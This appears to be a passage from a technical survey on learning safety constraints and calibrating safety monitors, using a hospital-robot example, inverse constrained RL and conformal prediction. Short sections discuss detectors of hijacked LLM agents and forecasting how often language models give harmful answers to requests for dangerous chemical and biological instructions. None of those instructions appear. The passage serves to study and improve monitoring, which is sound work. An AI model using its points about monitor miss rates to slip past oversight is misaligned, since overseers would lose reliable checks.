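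Suppose the template is "within two metres of a person, speed always stays below $v$". If the safe runs reached at most 0.7 metres per second near people and the slowest unsafe run reached 0.9, any $v$ between these values fits. With $v$ set to 0.8, a run that peaked at 0.7 passes by 0.1, and one that peaked at 1.2 fails by 0.4. Training can use the size of the failure as a cost. A nurse can read such a rule and object that 0.8 is too fast beside a patient on crutches. The same problem would be much harder to notice in the weights of a neural network. However, the program can only combine quantities that somebody chose to measure, so no setting of $v$ will capture contamination.

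### Where the labels in these experiments came from

In nearly all of this work, a script that knew the true cost or the true safety rule generated the labels.

| Study | Source of labels in the main experiments | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues (RLSF) | Script using the true cost | None |
| Low and Kumar (2024 version) | Script applying the hidden rule | None |
| Low and colleagues (TraCeS) | Script using the true cost and limit | One small study |
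| Li and colleagues (PbCRL) | Script using the true cost and limit | A language-model test |

These experiments test credit assignment. Scripts labelled only whole runs or segments as safe or unsafe, and the methods inferred enough about individual steps to train agents that mostly respected the hidden limit. The experiments do not test whether the labels match the harm.

PbCRL's experiments also relied on the true cost for their first round of fitting, which used recordings of an agent trained on that cost. Such an agent probably spends much of its time near the limit, where labels are most useful. A team that cannot specify the hazard has no such agent and would have to start from recordings of worse or simply different behaviour.

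Low and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by randomly reversing some of the scripted labels. They conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise, and three of their four tasks support this, with average costs below 25 when 10% of labels were wrong. In the fourth task, which uses a one-legged hopping robot, the average cost was 33.9 with only 5% of labels wrong, which is over the limit. The test covers only random errors, not a hazard that the labeller never sees.

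The TraCeS experiment with human labels removed the task's reward, and the agent only had to keep HalfCheetah upright for 150 steps. For each of three repetitions, a person watched 100 runs and marked the ones in which HalfCheetah fell. In 30 test runs per method, the TraCeS agent stayed up in 20, the RLSF agent in 15 and the agent with a separately learned cost and budget in 10. A difference of five runs in 30 could easily be due to chance. The person could also see every fall, so the experiment shows that TraCeS can learn from a human labeller when the hazard is visible.

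Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on a language model, using a dataset in which people had compared the harmfulness of replies. PbCRL scored better on harmlessness than the other methods they tried, but the scores came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The result shows that Gemini's scores agree with a cost fitted to people's judgements, but it does not measure harm separately.

Researchers could also use scripts to study poor labels, by hiding some hazards from the script. In the Goal task, the robot must avoid both marked danger zones and vases. A script could label runs unsafe only when the robot entered a danger zone, as though the labeller's camera could not see the vases, and the researchers could then count broken vases. If the agent broke more than an agent with no safety training, perhaps because the quickest way round a danger zone led through the vases, the extra breakage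 would be harm caused by fitting the labels well.

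## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

A nurse who steers the hospital robot around the isolation ward produces only safe runs, so a method that compares safe runs with unsafe ones can't be used. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* instead infers constraints from the safe runs and a known reward that describes what the nurse was trying to achieve. If the nurse passed up a route that would have earned more reward, a constraint probably ruled it out.

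### A detour on a small grid

Suppose the hospital floor is a 3-by-3 grid. The robot starts at the pharmacy in A1 and delivers to the ward in C1. It moves one cell at a time (up, down, left or right), never enters a cell twice, and loses 1 point of reward per move. The direct route through B1, the isolation ward, takes two moves. The nurse goes through the middle row, which takes four.

| | A | B | C |
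|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | never entered | never entered | never entered |
| **2** | nurse's route | nurse's route | nurse's route |
| **1** | pharmacy | never entered | ward |

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) describes an early method, which generates routes that pay better than the expert's and infers that each of them must break some constraint. Many sets of constraints usually satisfy this condition. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable they make the expert's behaviour. Under a set of constraints $C$, the probability of a permitted route $\xi$ is

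$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\text{ permitted by }C}e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the route's total reward and $\beta$ measures how closely the expert pursues reward. The best $C$ is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Since the demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, the only way to raise their probability is to make $Z(C)$ smaller, by forbidding well-paid routes that the expert didn't take. $C$ may not forbid anything the expert did.

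The grid has 11 possible routes. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities are:

| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the nurse's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 9.0% |
| B3 | 4 | 9.6% |
| B1 | 4 | 71% |
| B1 and B3 | 1 | 100% |
| B1 and the whole top row | 1 | 100% |

Forbidding B1 explains most of the detour, while forbidding B3 alone explains almost none of it. A larger map has too many combinations of constraints to check, so Scobee and Sastry's program adds one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most probability from routes the expert didn't take. It stops when another constraint would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the demonstrated ones.

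The result depends on when the program stops adding constraints. After forbidding B1, it can still raise the probability of the nurse's route from 71% to 100% by forbidding B3. This is an improvement of 0.34 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Scobee and Sastry use to measure how much two probability distributions differ. Their preferred threshold is 0.1, so the program would forbid B3 after a single trip. More trips would help if the nurse sometimes wanders, because one trip through B3 would show that it is permitted, and under the model 29% of trips go that way. If the nurse always takes the shortest safe route, more trips won't help, but a higher $\beta$ will. With $\beta=3$, wandering is very unlikely under the model, and the nurse's route already has a probability of 99% with only B1 forbidden.

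Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its cells, and it wrongly forbade three other cells.

### Training an agent to find the tempting routes

A real robot has far too many possible routes to list, so later methods find the high-reward ones by training an agent. Liu and colleagues describe the usual loop. An agent first trains with no constraint and takes the direct route. The expert never takes that route, so the program marks part of it as forbidden. The agent trains again and finds the next-best route, which the program also compares with the demonstrations. The loop ends when the agent behaves like the expert.

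*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the list of forbidden cells with a neural network that estimates the probability that an action is permitted in a given state. Each update raises this probability for the expert's steps and lowers it for the agent's. If both take the same step, such as leaving the pharmacy, its probability is both raised and lowered, which slows training and can lead the network to forbid safe steps. An extra loss term discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary.

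Although the demonstrations are safe, the agent in this loop has to try the forbidden routes before the program can mark them, so it needs a simulator or a place where accidents do no harm. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this with CF-KKT, a method that predicts the results of other actions instead of trying them. CF-KKT learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state, then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts what would happen. It uses the variations that would have received a higher reward than the expert did as unsafe examples.

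The justification assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best possible one within the constraints. Any variation that earns more, counting the best permitted continuation after it, must then break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert could have done better. This argument doesn't show which step breaks the constraint, so CF-KKT raises the average cost over the whole variation.

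In five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with CF-KKT's constraints broke the true constraint 35 to 97% less often than agents trained with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings. On one task with a four-legged robot, the violation rate was 2.8 steps per 1,000 with CF-KKT and 87.5 with ICSDICE. CF-KKT inferred its constraints from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. But CF-KKT needs a known reward, and its predictions become less reliable further from the demonstrations.

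### What an empty cell can mean

The nurse never entered B1 or B3. B1 is forbidden, but B3 could be a scanner room where a metal robot would be dangerous, or an ordinary corridor that is out of the way. The nurse's trips fit both possibilities. Scobee and Sastry note that a program that can forbid any combination of states and actions will always forbid everything the expert didn't do, because no other set of constraints makes the demonstrations more probable. Designers need further assumptions to choose among the sets of constraints that fit the demonstrations.

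Most methods assume that the reward is known. If the nurse takes the middle row to collect the post, but the designers' reward counts only time, the program will wrongly infer that B1 is forbidden. In their walking test, Scobee and Sastry estimated the reward from people crossing the same floor before the obstacle was there, so a change in route pointed to the obstacle. A hospital could take a similar precaution by estimating the reward from trips made before B1 became an isolation ward.

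Learning the reward and the constraint from the same demonstrations is much harder. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a safety limit allows one of two actions at most three quarters of the time. An expert would use that action exactly three quarters of the time whether they valued it slightly more than the alternative or a thousand times more.

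The expert must also be close to optimal. If the nurse avoids B1 out of habit, the program will treat B1 as forbidden. The opposite error, allowing something unsafe, is more dangerous. Scobee and Sastry's method cannot forbid anything the expert did, so a single hurried trip through the isolation ward would permanently mark B1 as allowed.

Designers usually prefer the fewest constraints that explain the behaviour, which here means forbidding B1 alone. This avoids needless prohibitions but misses any hazard that the expert had no reason to approach. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, the program missed a forbidden diagonal move because no sensible agent would have used it. Such a miss does no harm until the task changes. If the hospital then asks for linen to be carried from A3 to C3, a robot that has learned to avoid only B1 will take the direct route through B3.

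*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) reduces this ambiguity by combining demonstrations of different tasks that share the same constraints. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In the hospital, watching the nurse carry linen from A3 to C3 would be far more informative than watching another hundred trips from the pharmacy, because the nurse would either drive through B3 or detour around it.

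### Fencing off everything unfamiliar

*One-class learning* fits a boundary around the safe examples and treats everything outside it as unsafe. Learning the boundary requires neither a reward nor a simulator. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) divides the expert's data into boxes, each defined by ranges of quantities such as speed and distance, and then describes the region outside the boxes as a list of readable rules.

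On its own, this forbids every unfamiliar state. Baert and colleagues therefore use the reward again when they train an agent under the rules. They count how often the agent breaks each rule and delete the rules it almost never breaks. If an agent seeking reward keeps breaking a rule, the expert was probably giving up reward to obey it. This works like the grid example, but it also deletes rules about real hazards that the agent has no reason to approach in the current task.

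Deeper trees produce tighter rules, which tend to lower both the agent's cost and its reward. The safe region isn't always convex, since two boxes can form an L, though Baert and colleagues argue that it is convex because each box is. The support for their method therefore comes from its experiments.

In one experiment, researchers learned rules from recordings of cars on German motorways. Agents trained with these rules had fewer collisions and left the road less often than agents trained without them. Because the rules were readable, the researchers could spot a questionable one, which forced the car to move left in some situations only because the recorded drivers had done so. Another rule set a minimum speed of about 74 kilometres an hour, which a car slowing down for a traffic jam would break.

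### How safe the trained agents are

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which trains a classifier to estimate how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones, rather than inferring an explicit constraint. The agent receives mostly the task reward in familiar states and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also lowers the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state when that value exceeds the value of a matched step from the demonstrations. An agent that strays can still earn reward by returning to familiar states.

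The researchers recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with a person controlling the robot by keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with an agent that ignored safety and with VICRL, a method from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that estimates a probability distribution over constraints. Each cell gives the average cost per run, then the return.

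| Task | No constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 49.2 / 27.5 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 0 / 11.4 |
| Circle | 392.2 / 58.8 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 0 / 24.3 |
| Button | 299.3 / 19.5 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 0 / 14.1 |
| Push | 245.4 / 1.5 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 0 / 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30 to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that VICRL tends to constrain agents so much that they fail at complex tasks. The results for Button and Push support this. On Circle, however, VICRL was much safer than SafeQIL with almost the same return, and on Goal it was less safe than the unconstrained agent.

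The human incurred no cost on any task and earned higher returns than SafeQIL on three of the four. SafeQIL's returns on Button and Push were negative, so it didn't do those tasks well either. It incurred much less cost than an agent that ignores safety, but that is a weak result when the demonstrations were perfectly safe.

#### Adding a few bad runs

A few unsafe examples can resolve some of the ambiguity. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts with a large, mixed collection of successful runs, some safer than others, and a small set of runs known to be very unsafe. None of the runs has a reward or cost attached. OSIL uses the Bradley–Terry comparison model to learn a cost that is usually higher for the unsafe runs than for the mixed ones. It also trains the network to represent nearby steps of a run similarly, which improved safety in the paper's tests. The agent then imitates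 the mixed collection while avoiding actions that lead to high learned costs.

Some mixed runs are as unsafe as the bad ones, so some comparisons are wrong, but the method only needs the bad runs to be worse on average. Across six simulated tasks, OSIL outperformed the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8. When the researchers reduced the number of bad runs from 50 to 5 on one task, OSIL's results gradually worsened but were still better than those of the other methods.

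Burnwal and colleagues attribute the decline to poorer coverage of unsafe behaviour. The hospital could take its bad runs from incident records. If these contain only collisions, OSIL will learn to avoid collisions but will still imitate the successful deliveries in the mixed collection, including any that went through the isolation ward.

### A separate constraint or a corrected reward

Instead of inferring a constraint, designers could subtract a learned penalty from the reward and train an ordinary agent. Most methods that infer constraints already come close to this, because they solve

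$$\max_c\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_\pi\ \big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big]$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the average total of $f$ when policy $\pi$ acts, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $r$ the reward, $c$ the learned cost and $\lambda$ the price of a unit of cost. The agent looks for behaviour that beats the expert's, and the cost and price adjust until it can't find any.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth point out in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that $\lambda$ is often unnecessary. If the network can represent a cost of $c$, it can usually represent $2c$ or $10c$, so it can learn the product $\lambda c$ directly. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from behaviour. In their tests, this simpler method matched or outperformed more complicated ones and was easier to tune.

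*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the corrected reward needs less data in theory. The upper bound on the number of samples it needs is smaller by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is a factor of 10,000, though such worst-case bounds are a poor guide to the difference in practice.

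Inferring a separate constraint is useful because it can still apply after the reward changes. In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, a short cut has a reward of 10 and the expert's detour has a reward of 9. A penalty of 1.5 on the short cut is enough to make the robot choose the detour, as the expert did. If the detour's reward later falls to 8, perhaps because the hospital starts to value speed more, the robot takes the short cut, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. A constraint would still forbid the short cut. Yue and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for the critical states that the old and new environments share.

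That advantage depends on inferring the right constraint. When Baert and colleagues applied rules from a box-pushing task to a navigation task with the same robot, the return fell from 13.9 to 0.5. When they applied the navigation rules to box-pushing, the rules were too loose, and the cost rose from 26 to 55.

A learned constraint can also be wrong for a different machine because the point at which failure becomes inevitable depends on the machine. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains that these methods learn to forbid states past that point, not only states in which failure has happened. This is useful for the bag of sweets, because an expert avoids the yank as well as the spill. But a constraint learned from a light robot that stops within half a metre would let a heavier one get too close to a patient to stop in time.

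A corrected reward is therefore a reasonable choice for a robot that will keep the same job in the same building. If the designers expect to change the reward, they should infer a separate constraint and check it again for each new task or robot.

### When unsafe labels are worth their price

Demonstrations are the better choice when competent people already do the job, the designers know what those people are trying to achieve, and the hazard lies on an otherwise attractive route. All three conditions hold for the hospital's isolation ward.

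Demonstrations can also require far fewer runs than labels. SafeQIL used 40 demonstrations per task, while TraCeS used thousands of labelled runs. TraCeS achieved lower safety costs, but on a different set of tasks. Each demonstration also takes an expert's time, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many of them.

Unsafe labels are worth collecting when the agent will go where experts have had no reason to go, when the experts themselves sometimes break the rule, or when nobody can operate the machine well. They also show more directly whether experts avoid something because it is prohibited or out of habit. Designers can limit the number of labels they need by fitting both the smallest and the largest set of constraints that the demonstrations allow, then asking only about the differences. On the grid, the smallest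 set is B1 and the largest adds A3, B3 and C3. Another hundred pharmacy trips might never show whether those three cells are forbidden, but the nurse could label them on a floor plan in a minute, without sending the robot into any of them.

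## Setting the threshold and measuring misses

Designers can fit a learned cost to labels or infer it from demonstrations. Either way, they get a score for each action or run. To act on the score, for instance by stopping the hospital robot, they must choose a *threshold* at which a monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured this trade-off for a monitor that predicts when a robot gripper will fail to pick up an object. At one threshold, the monitor missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. At a less cautious threshold, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. If one grasp in 100 fails, the more cautious threshold catches 5 more failures over 10,000 grasps but raises 693 more false alarms. It is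 therefore worth choosing only if a miss is at least 139 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

The *base rate* is the share of cases that are truly unsafe. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is unsafe, and that a monitor misses 5% of unsafe actions and raises false alarms on 1% of safe ones. A million actions would then give, on average:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
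|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.94%. The monitor is still informative, because an action that sets it off is about 94 times as likely to be unsafe as an average action. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-m}{f}$$

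where $\pi$ is the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is 95 here. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, shows that at a base rate of 1%, this ratio must be at least 99 for half the alarms to be correct. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it must be at least 9,999. A monitor with 5% misses could then raise a false alarm on no more than about one safe action in 10,500.

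Test results can look much better than this if the test set contains many unsafe cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed runs by software agents, tested on data in which 87% of runs failed. About 97 to 99% of the detector's alerts were correct. If it still caught 63% of failures and raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs, only 25% of its alerts would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

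A detector can rank cases well and still raise mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that would score a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time. With 2% of runs under attack and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. It also flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, so the share of correct alerts depends on which harmless cases the test includes.

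The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. If the hospital robot takes 100,000 actions a day, the monitor in the table will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Pausing for two seconds after each would take about half an hour a day, which may be acceptable. Calling a nurse each time would not be acceptable, and staff would soon ignore the calls. *Structural Baselines* recommends setting the threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle.

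A second check on the flagged actions can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 47% of the actions flagged by both checks will be unsafe, but the share of unsafe actions missed will rise from 5% to almost 10%. Two models trained on the same labels are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as another sensor.

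### Calibrating the miss rate on unsafe examples

The share of correct alarms depends on the base rate, but the miss rate concerns only unsafe cases. Designers can therefore control it using unsafe examples alone. *Conformal calibration* does this without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed:

1. Set aside $n$ unsafe examples that played no part in fitting the score.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
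3. Choose a limit $e$ on the miss rate, and let $k$ be the whole part of $e(n+1)$.
4. Raise an alarm for any new case whose score is at least as high as the $k$-th smallest.

Suppose the hospital has 39 held-out recordings of the robot hitting something and wants to miss at most 5% of collisions. Then $e(n+1)=0.05\times 40=2$, so $k=2$. If the lowest scores are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.35, the threshold is 0.31.

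The proof takes only a few lines. If the new collision is of the same kind as the 39 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if its score is below 0.31, which puts it in one of the two lowest places. The chance of that is at most 2/40, or 5%. In general,

$$P(\text{miss})\le\frac{k}{n+1}\le e$$

Old and new cases are "of the same kind" if they are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have appeared is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable.

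The threshold exists only if $k$ is at least 1, so a 5% limit needs at least 19 unsafe examples and a 1% limit needs at least 99. With fewer examples, designers can meet the limit only by raising alarms more or less regardless of the score. Luo and colleagues prove that a method that uses only the order of the scores must raise false alarms on at least $1-(1+n)e$ of safe cases. With 49 unsafe examples and a 1% limit, such a method must raise false alarms on at least half of safe cases, however good the score is.

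#### What a 1% limit means

The limit applies to the miss rate averaged over all the sets of examples that the designers might have collected. With 99 examples and a 1% limit, the threshold is the lowest of the 99 scores. Its true miss rate exceeds $p$ only if all 99 examples scored above the lowest fraction $p$ of unsafe cases, which has probability $(1-p)^{99}$. The true miss rate therefore has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 3%. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold misses less than 1%, designers need 299 examples if they again use the lowest score.

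Luo and colleagues emphasise that their method needs far fewer examples than a standard statistical guarantee, which in their analysis requires a number proportional to $1/e^2$. Their formula for the standard guarantee gives about 15,000 examples for a 1% limit with 95% confidence. This comparison overstates the saving, because 299 examples are enough for the same limit and confidence when no calibration example falls below the threshold.

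The limit also applies only on average across kinds of unsafe case. If a tenth of collisions happen at night, a monitor could miss 10% of those and none of the others and still meet a 1% limit. Designers can calibrate a separate threshold for night-time, but this requires 99 night-time collisions.

Misses may also come in clusters, because the limit applies to each new case separately and doesn't prevent one miss from making the next more likely. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will have at most one collision, but more to a company whose fleet relies on the same warning system. In their driving data, the miss rate varied little between random splits of the recordings, so clustering doesn't seem to have been a problem.

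#### Tests on cars and robots

Luo and colleagues' main test used a driver alert. A program predicted where nearby vehicles would go, and the score was the predicted distance to the closest one, adjusted so that vehicles ahead counted as nearer than vehicles to the side. The researchers calibrated the threshold on 50 to 70 unsafe situations recorded in Boston and Singapore. The miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

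When random numbers replaced the gripper monitor's score, the miss rate still stayed within its limit, but the monitor raised false alarms on 90 to 95% of successful grasps. Meeting a conformal limit on misses is therefore no evidence that the score tracks safety, and designers should report the false-alarm rate alongside the limit.

In the driving test, a formula labelled a situation unsafe if another vehicle came too close. Feldman and colleagues applied the idea to labels based on human judgement. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated drone flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. In repeated tests with 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, the average miss rate was within the chosen limit. Their method compares each new state with the recorded unsafe states, and they prove that it can use the same examples for fitting and calibration, which helps when unsafe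 examples are scarce.

Feldman and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the limit. If a share $\beta$ of runs becomes unsafe and the warning system misses at most a share $e$ of those, then at most $e\beta$ of all runs will become unsafe without a warning. One of their simulated drones crashed in 52% of flights, so a 10% limit on misses would mean that at most 5.2% of flights crash without a warning. When they used the warnings to switch the drone to a backup controller, which steered it towards earlier safe flights, crashes fell to 14%. This was above 5.2% because the backup doesn't always succeed after a warning.

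*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal calibration in a similar way, to hand control to a fallback when a robot is likely to spill a bottle. Other recent work calibrates on successful runs instead. The detector in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm during a successful run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) takes the same approach but describes its limit as approximate because it omits a correction for small samples. Calibrating on successful runs requires no unsafe examples, but it doesn't limit misses. A buyer who sees "95% guaranteed" should ask whether the figure refers to false alarms or misses.

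### What a clean test supports

When a test finds no failures, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 runs, this is

$$0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

Designers who see no failures in 3,000 independent runs can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than about 5% of the time. In general, the limit after $n$ runs without a failure is about $3/n$.

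An upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate may still be too high. A fleet of hospital robots that makes 1,000 deliveries a day could fail once a day at that rate. Three million runs without a failure would be needed to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, and the count would restart after a major update to the policy.

The runs must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand trips along the same corridor on a quiet night are weak evidence about trips during visiting hours. Reviewers must be able to recognise failures too. If they notice only half of them, 3,000 runs without a recorded failure support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. If they can't see a hazard at all, the test can't set a limit on how often it occurs.

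### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Designers can learn more from a test if they measure how close each case came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models, which can give a different answer each time they receive the same query. A query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one if it is sent 10,000 times. The paper calls the probability of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. It estimates this probability for a few hundred or a thousand queries, then forecasts the highest elicitation probability among many more queries.

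The forecast relies on a regularity from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For many distributions, when $n$ is large,

$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-b}$$

with constants $c$ and $b$ that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose, to simplify, that a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two values below.

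| Share of queries that are riskier | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | $10^{-4}$ |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% |

The exponent shrinks from 6 in the first row to 4 in the second, a factor of two thirds. The formula applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is that a service with 100,000 queries should expect one query with about a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, even if none of the 1,000 test queries produced one.

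Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

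In most of these tests, an output counted as harmful only if it was one particular sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword indicating useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a clean test is misleading, but the forecasts can be off by a factor of ten or more, which is too much for checking a tight safety budget.

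Estimating small probabilities by sampling a model's answers takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They then weight each harmful answer by how probable it is under the original model relative to the unsafe version. This *importance sampling* needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals and a second program to judge which answers are harmful.

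For even rarer events, with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. They suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks may do better with a method that tends to overestimate.

All these forecasts depend on the test queries being representative of those in use. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in ten million to 28%. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries in use differ from those in the test.

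A robotics team could try a similar forecast using the smallest distance between robot and person on each run. The team would have to assume that collisions continue the pattern of the closest passes. That assumption fails if collisions have other causes, as the rear-end near-crashes in the 100-Car data suggest.

### Harm that the calibration set leaves out

Suppose the hospital's monitor has a certified miss rate of 1%, but a fifth of the real harm is contamination, which nobody has labelled and the monitor never catches. The overall miss rate is then

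$$0.2\times 100\%+0.8\times 1\%=20.8\%$$

The certificate is still correct for the kinds of harm in the calibration set. Tightening it to 0.1% would take at least 999 unsafe examples and would reduce the overall rate only to about 20.1%. Finding and labelling the contaminated runs would reduce it far more. The calculation depends on an estimate of how much harm nobody has labelled, which can't be obtained from the calibration data. Estimating how many kinds of harm remain unseen requires separate methods.

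#### Errors in the labels

Label errors can make a conformal limit too cautious or too lax. If labellers mark harmless runs as unsafe, some low scores enter the calibration set and lower the threshold, so the monitor catches more real harm than the limit requires but raises more false alarms. If labellers overlook unsafe runs at random, the remaining examples are representative and the limit holds. But if they overlook the subtle cases, and these also get low learned scores, the threshold will be too high. When the labellers and the monitor miss the same fifth of the harm, the overall miss rate is again 20.8%.

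Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, observed both effects in image and simulated data. Their method outputs a set of possible labels for each item, calibrated so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time. When they calibrated it on one person's labels, about 5% of which disagreed with the majority, the sets contained the true label 93% of the time. When they relabelled cases from the rarest class as the most common class, the sets contained the true label less often. They conclude that users can normally ignore label noise. However, overlooked hazards are much like the relabelled rare class, because unsafe runs are rare and labellers who miss the harm mark them safe.

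*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to correct the threshold when the rate of label errors is known. The correction assumes that, among cases with the same true label, errors don't depend on what the case looks like. This assumption fails in the hospital because the cameras show collisions but not contamination.

When two people label the data, Feldman and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate monitor on each person's unsafe examples and checking whether each monitor catches the other person's examples. If both monitors do, the team can pool the labels. Otherwise, it can keep both monitors and raise an alarm when either one is triggered, which respects both people's limits but causes more false alarms.

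#### Changes after calibration

A change in how often unsafe cases occur affects the share of alarms that are correct but not the miss rate. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by deleting safe examples from their data. A change in the mix of unsafe cases is more serious because it can raise the miss rate. Feldman and colleagues calibrated a drone monitor with a 5% limit on the miss rate, then varied how often the drone hit each of two groups of pillars. The miss rate stayed near 5% when the calibration data included at least a quarter of each kind of collision. When they left one kind out, it rose significantly as that kind became more common.

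*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds how much a change in conditions can raise the miss rate, using *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. When the calibration examples are independent, a distance of 0.1 between old and new unsafe cases can add at most 10 percentage points to the average miss rate, raising a 1% limit to 11%. A small shift can therefore matter far more than the choice between a 1% and a 2% limit. Designers rarely know the distance in advance, and training an agent against the learned cost can itself cause the shift.

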